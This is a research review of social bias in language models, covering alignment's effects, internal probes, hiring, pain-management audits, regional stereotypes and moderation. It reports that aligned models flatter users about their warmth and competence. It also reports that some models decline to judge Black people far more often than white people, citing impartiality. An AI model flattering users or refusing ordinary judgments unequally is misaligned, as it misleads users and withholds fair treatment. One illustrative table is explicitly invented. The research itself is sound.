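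The researchers also looked for the internal states that produce this preference. They disrupted a model's representation of the group, here "Italy", and then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought the preference back. They also copied states between the base and aligned versions of the same model. Alignment left the pattern largely intact. This is good evidence that alignment does not remove the difference, though the internal tests used models with only about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the study measured the probability of sentences rather than answers to users.

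### Black as a race and black as a color

Alignment can also worsen a model's results on indirect tests of bias. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts containing the words "black" and "white" or typical Black and White names. In the indirect task, the model paired "black" with one of two words, such as "grenade" and "walkman", and "white" with the other. In the direct task, it rated its agreement with a statement making the same pairing. Other prompts used unpleasant and pleasant words, or words for guilt and innocence.

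The table shows how often the model linked "black" with the negative word.

| Task | Base model | Aligned model | Model with no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Indirect | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

The base model's 49.6 percent on the direct task is about what random answers would produce, so its answers didn't clearly favor the stereotype that the aligned model rejected.

The rise on the indirect task seems to have occurred because the aligned model treated "black" and "white" as colors unless something in the prompt pointed to race. When Sun and colleagues told the model to consider the two words purely as colors, it linked "black" with the negative word 93.6 percent of the time, almost the same as without the instruction. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure for the Black names was 38.5 percent, meaning the model gave the negative word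 to the White name more often.

To check this, the researchers examined the smaller Llama 3 8B. They asked it whether a placeholder word referred to race or color, and recorded the probability of each answer. Then they asked again, but replaced the internal state for the placeholder with the one the model had computed for "black" or "white" in the word-pairing task. If this made "color" more probable, the model had been processing the word as a color. They repeated the procedure for each of the model's layers, the successive stages through which it processes a text, and averaged the results:

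race-blind score = change in P(color) − change in P(race)

For example, if the copied state raised the probability of "color" by 0.12 and lowered that of "race" by 0.07, the score would be 0.19.

| Words in the indirect task | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | -0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colors | 0.189 | -0.022 |
| Typical Black and White names | -0.345 | -0.038 |

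The aligned model processed the two words almost exactly as it did when told they were colors. The base model leaned only slightly toward race in all three cases.

Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment training makes a model careful about race only when the model represents the topic as race. If it represents "black" as a color, the training doesn't stop it from pairing the word with "grenade".

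They tested this by strengthening the representation of race in the aligned 8B model. In one experiment, they took the internal states for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model did the word-pairing task. This technique, called steering, reduced the biased pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. It worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

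In another experiment, they trained the model further on 431 examples that treated the two words as races. This reduced the biased pairings to about 42 percent. When they changed only the early layers, biased answers to the direct task also fell, from 61.1 to 11.5 percent. Changing only the late layers was less effective and raised the share of responses without a clear answer from 0.7 to 17.4 percent.

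The steering result is good evidence that the representation of race affects the answers. The result from further training is weaker evidence, because the training examples also described discrimination, such as corporate bias that often causes Black and White employees to experience workplace policies differently. The model may therefore have learned to avoid stereotypes as well as to recognize race.

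The researchers looked for the cause of the gap between direct and indirect answers in the 8B model, where the gap was much smaller than in the 70B model. The aligned 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1 percent of the direct prompts, compared with 8.1 percent for the aligned 70B model.

It is also unclear whether the indirect result is about race. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. But English links the color black with misfortune, and many pistols are black. A model that reads the words as colors could pair "black" with "pistol" without associating Black people with weapons. The results for names suggest that the aligned 70B model overcorrected when the task was clearly about people.

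### Reading warmth and competence inside a model

Researchers can also look for a model's impressions of people in its internal states, which are lists of numbers. They usually use a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to predict a property, such as whether a message comes from a warm or a cold person. If an internal state were only the numbers 2, 1 and 4, and the weights were 0.5, -1 and 0.25, the total would be 1 - 1 + 1 = 1, and the probe would predict "warm" because the total is above 0. Researchers choose the weights by fitting them to examples with known answers, then test the probe on new examples.

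In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) trained probes for warmth and competence on three aligned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model write roughly 275,000 messages from imaginary users with traits such as "friendly and meticulous". They then gave the messages back to the model and trained the probes to recover the traits from its internal states.

The probes identified warmth correctly 80 to 90 percent of the time and competence 75 to 85 percent. When the user asked "What is your impression of me?", the models' answers matched the traits only 48 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models tended to call everyone warm and competent. Their base versions were also inaccurate but didn't necessarily flatter the user, so alignment may have added the flattery.

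Deas and McKeown then applied the probes to matched texts in African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans speak, and in the English typical of White Americans. In Llama 3.1 8B, the African American Language versions scored much lower on competence and slightly lower on warmth. An aligned model's output can therefore call users competent while its internal states rank them unequally.

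This looks like alignment training hiding the difference, but the study didn't train probes on the base models, so it can't show whether alignment increased, reduced or preserved it. A probe can also find information that a model never uses. The models hedged more in replies to real users with lower competence scores, but a vague question could cause both the hedging and the low score. The scores also describe the writers of individual messages, and a low score doesn't mean that the model attributes less thought or feeling to the writer.

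### Differences that training adds

The clearest evidence that alignment creates differences comes from hiring. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared the base and aligned versions of ten models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. Alignment made the models' preference for female and Black candidates about five times as large and their penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large, although employers have often discriminated against all three groups.

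However, the base models hardly considered qualifications either. Alignment increased the weight of every qualification by 235 to 352 percent. A base model that chooses almost at random will show little bias, whatever associations it has learned. The penalty for disability grew by 152 percent, so it became smaller relative to the weight of qualifications. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew by 396 and 413 percent, more than the weight of any qualification, so they are stronger evidence of a new difference.

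*Monocultural Biases* (2026) found a similar combination in OLMo 3. Age bias in hiring worsened when developers trained the model on example answers, the same stage in which qualifications gained the most influence. Later alignment stages hardly changed the bias.

Refusals can also create a difference between groups. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, told aligned models that another person had drawn a colored chip and reported its color. The models could estimate how reliable the report was or decline to judge the person. Declining amounted to a reliability of 0.5, which made the report worthless as evidence. In the most extreme case, a model declined to judge 46 percent of people described as Black and 9 percent of those described as white.

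When the models gave an estimate, they rated Black people as slightly more reliable, so leaving out the refusals would hide the problem. If a model rated everyone it judged at 0.7, the refusal rates above would bring the average reliability to 0.61 for Black people and 0.68 for white people. Arnold and colleagues attribute the refusals to alignment, which is plausible because the models often gave impartiality as the reason for refusing, but they didn't report a comparison with base models.

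### Is the association still there?

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that alignment teaches a model to give the unbiased answer but leaves the biased association in place "to drive its decisions". It also argues that these associations grow stronger as models get larger. The paper is a commentary with no new data, and it relies partly on the studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues. Two of the three researchers also worked on the study of faces.

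*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models showed little open prejudice when a prompt mentioned race, but substantial bias when the only clue to race was the use of African American English. The contrast was especially strong in models trained on human feedback.

There is also evidence that much of the masking comes from refusals. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven aligned models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked to choose a group to fit a description, the models refused 13.6 percent of negative descriptions involving race but only 3.4 percent of positive ones. When they did answer, they almost always made the stereotyped choice. The positive descriptions included "refined" and the negative ones "backwards", which are close to Haslam's uniquely human traits. But the words also differ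 in desirability, like the adjectives in the German dialect study.

The evidence largely supports the claim that associations survive alignment. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotyped preferences, and much of what produces them inside a model, remain after training. It is much less certain that these associations drive decisions. If they did so consistently, we would expect aligned models to disadvantage Black job candidates, but nearly all the aligned models Wang and colleagues tested favored them.

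Changing the prompt also changes indirect bias, even though it doesn't alter the model. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compared questions that named a group with questions that only hinted at it. The gap in bias was 0.25 points. It fell to 0.10 when the prompt included a safety instruction, and to 0.04 when it included a few worked examples. The safety instruction reduced indirect bias by 59 percent on average, but the reduction varied by model, from 38 percent in Llama 3.1 8B to 90 percent in Qwen3 32B.

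A follow-up question can have a similar effect. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) describes a demonstration in which GPT-4o sorted words between Sara and John, giving all the family words to Sara and all the career words to John. When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", the model replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. Hills didn't measure how much the question reduces bias. Apsel and Jones found that letting a model reason before answering can greatly reduce its bias on the word test, though not in every model.

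An association could survive training and still produce these results, because a prompt can change how a model uses what it has learned without erasing it. But the results make it harder to treat a score on an indirect test as the model's real view of a group.

Instructions don't always help either. When Arnold and colleagues warned models that reports are sometimes inaccurate, the models refused about twice as often. Telling them that descriptions of people were irrelevant made them decline to judge most people, including those without a description. Feedback worked better. In a longer version of the task, the models were told after each round whether the report had been true, and by the last rounds the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 in four of the five models and settings tested.

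### Safety training and the attribution of mind

*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* is closer to the question of mind, but it does not cover human groups. The researchers interfered with the internal signal that makes three small aligned models refuse harmful requests. They then compared how much the altered and unaltered models rated various things as having minds, emotions, intentions and free will.

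Without the signal, ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 rose by 2.3 points for both chatbots and natural things such as the ocean, 2.1 for machines and 1.6 for animals. Ratings for humans rose by 0.7 points, which was on the border of statistical significance. The study doesn't print the questions about humans or compare human groups. The altered models were about as good as before at working out what characters in stories think and want, so the change didn't come from a general loss of social reasoning.

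The researchers also compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 8B. In each, they found the difference in internal states between refusing a harmful request and complying with it, and the difference between attributing a mind to something (saying that a cow has intentions, for example) and denying it one. In the base model, these two differences were almost unrelated. After alignment, the states for attributing a mind had moved away from those for refusal and closer to those for compliance. Statements about the physical properties of the same things showed no such shift.

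Developers have reasons to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious, but no obvious reason to reduce how much mind it attributes to cows, so the effect on cows is probably accidental. Safety training can therefore change how much mind a model attributes to something without anyone intending it. It could in principle affect some human groups more than others, for example if the training data often mentions a group in connection with harmful requests. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested this.

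A researcher could compare the base and aligned versions of a model by giving both unfinished passages about mourners of different nationalities and measuring the probability each version assigns to "regret", "contempt", "joy" and "anger" as the next word. Base models can continue such a passage even when they fail to answer a question about it.

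## Whether the differences change decisions about people

Attributing less pain or intelligence to one group harms someone only if the model's advice depends on the attribution and that person ends up worse off because of the advice. Suppose a hospital's model is given descriptions of two patients with the same broken leg. It rates one patient's pain as lower and therefore recommends a weaker drug, which the doctor prescribes. The lower rating would do no harm if the model chose the drug from the diagnosis alone, or if the doctor ignored the recommendation. The model could also recommend unequal treatment while rating their pain equally, for example because it predicts that one patient is more likely to become addicted.

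Most audits compare cases that are identical except for who the person is. As *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out, this design can show that the person's identity changed the answer, but not why. In studies from earlier sections, GPT-4's word associations predicted its choices between two people, models recommended people with competent-looking faces for jobs, and people who rated immigrants as less human chose longer jail sentences. None of these studies showed that the attribution itself caused the decision.

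Pain is the clearest case to study because it falls under experience in the survey by Gray and colleagues, and because doctors base treatment partly on how much pain they think a patient feels. A model that underestimated a group's pain would be attributing less experience to that group, rather than fewer secondary emotions.

### Race and pain in human judgment

*Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found in four experiments that Americans, including nurses and nursing students, assume Black people feel less pain than White people. Black participants shared this assumption, so it isn't simply a preference for one's own group. Two further experiments traced it to perceived status and the hardship or privilege that comes with it, rather than to race itself.

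In a 2016 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, half of the White medical trainees believed false claims about how Black and White bodies differ. These trainees also thought that a Black patient was in less pain. According to the review *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism*, these claims included the idea that Black people have thicker skin and less sensitive nerve endings. It also describes an emergency room where Black patients with broken limbs were less likely than White patients to receive painkillers, although both groups reported similar pain.

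*Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs* (Liu, Chuang and Wang, 2024) found that Chinese observers judged the pain of East Asian people more strictly than that of Black and White people, so people don't always underrate the pain of other groups.

### Asking models about race and pain

Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked models directly, "What is the difference in pain threshold between Black and white patients?" GPT-4 correctly answered every time that there is none. Google's Bard also described no difference, but suggested that some Black patients hide pain because they see it as weakness. Claude sometimes claimed a biological difference, saying that Black people have more of a receptor involved in detecting pain, which would, if anything, make them more sensitive to pain.

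Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, repeated the 2016 experiment with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They had the models answer as trainees matched to the 222 original trainees by age, sex and year of training. The models rated the pain of a Black and a White patient and judged statements about race, 11 of which were false. Gemini Pro endorsed 24 percent of the false statements, compared with 12 percent for the human trainees and 9 percent for GPT-4.

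Pain ratings did not differ significantly between Black and White patients. But raters who endorsed more false beliefs were less likely to rate a Black patient's pain above 7 out of 10. This analysis combined the models with the trainees, and its estimate of the effect was very imprecise. Mitchell (2024) wrote in *All Too Human*, a press release from Rodman's hospital, that both models and people underassessed Black patients' pain "across the board", which overstates the paper's findings. The models also weren't asked to recommend a treatment, so the study doesn't show whether their pain ratings would affect treatment decisions.

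Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* describes a study in which researchers gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real cases, changed only the patient's race and sex, and found no differences in the opioid treatment that the models recommended.

### An audit of seventeen models

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested a wider range of models in November 2026. They used 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public collection designed by a clinician, and six acute cases that they drafted with Claude, such as a kidney stone and a broken thigh. Each patient appeared as a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while others gave a name such as Greg Baker or Lakisha Washington.

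The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10. For the Q-Pain cases, they also decided whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high. The table shows results for these cases when the prompt stated the patient's race and sex. Each difference shown is the largest gap between the White man and any other patient.

| Model | Pain rating, White man | Largest difference | Opioid offered, White man | Largest difference |
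|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.59 | +0.05 (Hispanic woman) | 97% | -2.0 points (White woman) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.61 | -0.07 (Asian woman) | 91% | +2.0 points (White woman) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.30 | -0.09 (White woman) | 95% | +1.3 points (Black man) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.80 | -0.03 (Black man) | 100% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 7.59 | +0.15 (Black man) | 97% | -1.3 points (Black woman) |
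| Qwen3 235B | 7.76 | +0.09 (Black man) | 100% | -0.7 points (Asian woman) |

The full audit covered 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with reasoning on and off. None of its 1,386 comparisons remained significant after Young and Matthews corrected for the number of tests. A lack of significant differences can simply mean too little data, so they also tested whether the differences were small enough to ignore. A change of about two points in a pain rating matters to patients. On the Q-Pain cases, no difference in pain ratings exceeded 0.17 points, and the data ruled out differences of more than about a quarter of a point.

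The evidence about opioids is less precise. For 9 of the 238 differences in opioid offers on the Q-Pain cases, the data could not rule out a gap of more than 10 percentage points. When Young and Matthews corrected for the number of tests within each configuration, six differences remained significant, and all six favored Black patients. For example, DeepSeek with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men 10 points more often than to White men.

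The names used in an audit can easily produce a false result. The six acute cases used two names per group, and one name, Greg Baker, was the main reason Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. His average rating was 7.67, while the other 15 names averaged between 7.73 and 7.83. If he had been the only White man, the model would have appeared biased against White men.

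Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. For the White man, Llama 3.2 3B recommended the high dose in 93 percent of its answers and Gemma 3 12B in 6 percent. A hospital's choice of model could therefore affect treatment much more than the patient's race did in this test.

The audit is good evidence that these models don't underrate minority patients' pain in short, clearly written cases. It is less informative about real medical notes. The medical details of the Q-Pain cases explained 79 to 99 percent of the variation in pain ratings, which left little for patients' identity to explain. The correct answer in all 50 cases was to offer a low dose, so the test can't show whether models offer some patients opioids they shouldn't have. The proprietary models were also small, fast versions rather than their developers' most capable ones. Young and Matthews paid for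 the audit through DeepNeuro.ai, a company they own, and published all 58,080 model answers.

### Audits that found differences

In *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 1,000 acute-pain cases, half of them involving cancer, and described each patient in 34 ways, including one without demographic details. The models often recommended more or stronger opioids for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients, even though they also labelled these patients as high risk. The models gave low-income and unemployed patients elevated risk scores too, but recommended opioids for them less often.

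For Black patients, this is the reverse of the human pattern, and the few differences that Young and Matthews found are in the same direction. Prescribing more opioids isn't necessarily better care, because it also raises the risk of addiction.

The same team also tested nine models on emergency cases. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other patients with identical symptoms. This may be a harmful stereotype, but it doesn't suggest that the models attribute less feeling to these patients.

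Qwen suggested that women need less pain medication, according to *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of three Chinese models. This result does match a human pattern. Young and Matthews cite an emergency department study in which 60 percent of women and 67 percent of men received a painkiller, despite similar pain scores.

The dismissive view can also come from the doctor's question. Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, asked GPT-4o leading questions. One was whether to refer patients over 85 with cancer pain to specialists "considering pain is a natural process with aging". GPT-4o strongly recommended the referral, but graders judged about a third of its answers to the leading questions biased.

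Some audits report how often an answer changes when the patient's identity changes, which can exaggerate bias because models also change their answers at random. In an earlier audit of emergency triage by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of answers, depending on the model. But Young and Matthews also cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which six models changed between 2.5 and 23.7 percent of their clinical decisions when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

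Few audits consider what happens to patients. Young and Matthews describe an exception, in which Jarrett and colleagues took patients' actual outcomes into account when judging models' decisions about which emergency patients to treat first. Mentions of homelessness, drug use or psychiatric illness changed the order in harmful ways, while mentions of race, language and insurance did not. The study tested whether the decisions could hurt patients, but not whether the models attributed less pain to homeless patients.

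### Thirty-four regions of China

Medical cases contain details that largely determine the answer, but *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* gave six models almost no information about a person except where they came from. The models first rated, from 1 to 5, how well four warmth traits and four competence traits fit their impression of people from each of China's 34 provincial-level regions.

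The tendency to rate warmer regions as less competent was strongest in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (a correlation of -0.56) and weakest in GPT-5.4 (-0.16), the only model in which it was not statistically significant. These are some of DeepSeek V4 Flash's ratings:

| People from | Friendliness | Caring | Intelligence | Ambition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Sichuan | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
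| Xizang (Tibet) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Most of the eight traits concern character, but intelligence is close to agency in Gray and colleagues' sense. A 2 on this scale means intelligence fits the model's impression of Tibetans only weakly. This rating is some of the most direct evidence that a current model openly attributes less of a mental capacity to one group than to another. But the prompt asked for the model's "default impression", so the rating may repeat a stereotype from the training text.

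The models then chose between two people who differed only in their region. Each of the nine tasks covered every pair of regions in both orders. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, the model chose one region in all of its pairings and another in none. The prompts required a choice, which can make a slight preference look extreme.

Only four of the nine tasks are decisions about how to treat someone. In these, the model picks a student for an exchange program, a romantic partner, a partner for a project, or a person to trust with an important matter. The other five are closer to stereotypes than to decisions, because the model predicts who will do better at university or in research, or guesses who is more likely to have a certain job, such as courier or lawyer.

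The study compares a region's stereotype scores, and how often models choose people from that region, with the size of the region's economy. Economy size correlated on average at 0.81 with competence ratings and 0.76 with choices about work. The study doesn't test whether the stereotype scores predict the choices, and the two may go together only because both reflect regional wealth.

GLM-5.2's results suggest that the ratings don't determine the choices. Its rankings of the regions' competence correlated with those of the other five models at 0.89 to 0.94, but its choices about education correlated with theirs at only -0.02 to 0.40. The scores for every region are published, so another researcher could compare the ratings with the choices directly.

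### Recognizing dehumanizing language

Websites can also use models for content moderation, which means deciding which posts break the rules. In *Beyond Hate Speech*, Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) studied whether models recognize dehumanizing posts, and a later version of their paper covers four models from 2023 to 2025. They took 906 posts that other researchers had labelled as dehumanizing, often because the posts compared a group to rats, cockroaches or germs. In one test, they mixed these with 906 other posts, of which 414 were hateful and 492 were not. In a harder test, all of the other posts were hateful but not dehumanizing.

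The table shows each model's best accuracy over several kinds of prompt. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Model | Mixed posts | Other hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.7% | 68.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.3% | 50.3% |

Claude needed examples of dehumanizing posts to do this well. Without them, its accuracy in the harder test was only 54.2 percent. The models most often confused dehumanization with derogation (open insults). One post that Claude wrongly called dehumanizing told a group to shut up and stay in the kitchen, which is hateful but doesn't deny anyone's humanity.

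Claude also did badly when Saffari and colleagues counted the posts it labeled subtly dehumanizing. Its accuracy in the harder test fell to about 54 percent because it gave that label to most of the other hateful posts. Subtle forms matter most for infrahumanization, but the collection is a poor test of them because a story that only leaves out a group's grief would not count as hate speech.

The errors differed by group. Mistral missed dehumanizing posts most often when they were about refugees or South Asians, and Claude missed them most often when they were about lesbians or immigrants. Mistral wrongly flagged posts as dehumanizing most often when they were about gay men, Chinese people or trans people.

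Some of these differences may come from the way Saffari and colleagues calculated the error rates. They divided the false alarms for each group by all the posts about that group, including the dehumanizing ones, which can't cause a false alarm. Suppose a model wrongly flags half of the hateful posts that aren't dehumanizing about each of two groups. If 80 of 100 posts about gay men are of this kind, the model makes 40 errors, a rate of 40 percent. If only 20 of 100 posts about refugees are, it makes 10 errors, a rate of 10 percent, even though it is equally likely to wrongly flag such a post about either group.

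Failing to detect dehumanizing language is different from producing it. A model can miss an unfamiliar metaphor about refugees even if it attributes a full inner life to them, or write stories in which refugees never feel regret or hope even if it catches every comparison to rats. The consequences also differ, because when a moderation system misses a dehumanizing post, refugees continue to see abuse that someone else wrote. A false alarm in the harder test would often do little damage, because the post was hateful anyway and a website might remove it for that reason.

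### Does the decision follow the attribution?

None of these studies changes how much mind or emotion a model attributes to a group and then measures whether its decisions change. Young and Matthews come closest to measuring both attributions and decisions, because each answer contained a pain rating and a treatment.

In Young and Matthews's trial run, the six acute cases gave the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10, instead of a sentence about how the patient was behaving. Two of the four models copied the number every time, and the other two usually did. A copied rating can't reveal bias, so Young and Matthews then removed the number. The table gives a rough comparison of the models' answers with and without it.

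| Model | Pain rating without the number | Pain rating with it | Strong opioid without the number | Strong opioid with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.72 | 8.33 | 29% | 47% |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.07 | 8.50 | 47% | 49% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7.56 | 8.30 | 51% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.33 | 8.50 | 48% | 50% |

In three of the models, the pain rating rose by 0.7 to 1.4 points, but strong opioids became only about 2 percentage points more common. These models may have chosen the drug based on the diagnosis, since a model that always prescribed strong opioids in exactly three of the six cases would prescribe them 50 percent of the time. Only Gemma prescribed strong opioids noticeably more often as its pain ratings rose. The trial run also left out the patient's behavior, so the comparison is confounded.

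A model's pain ratings and treatment decisions can move in opposite directions. When Young and Matthews enabled reasoning in DeepSeek, it rated pain in the Q-Pain cases about 0.4 points higher but offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. So a gap in pain ratings between two groups would not necessarily lead to a gap in treatment.

A researcher could test this by first letting a model judge the pain itself and then giving it the same rating for every patient. Here are invented results for a model that does show a gap:

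| Prompt | High dose, White patient | High dose, Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| The model rates the pain itself (8 for the White patient, 7 for the Black patient) | 60% | 40% |
| The prompt gives a rating of 8 for both | 60% | 55% |

Giving both patients the same pain rating reduces the gap from 20 points to 5. Three quarters of the gap therefore depended on how much pain the model attributed to each patient, and the rest has another cause. The same method would work for a complex emotion such as remorse. A model could recommend sentences for two defendants from different groups, first after judging how remorseful each one is and then after reading that both are equally remorseful.

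Even then, the harm would depend on how the reader responds to the advice. Rodman told Mitchell that in his team's research, people tend to agree with a model that confirms what they already think and to ignore one that gives a better answer than their own. A model that underrated Black patients' pain might therefore do the most harm when the doctor already underrates it.
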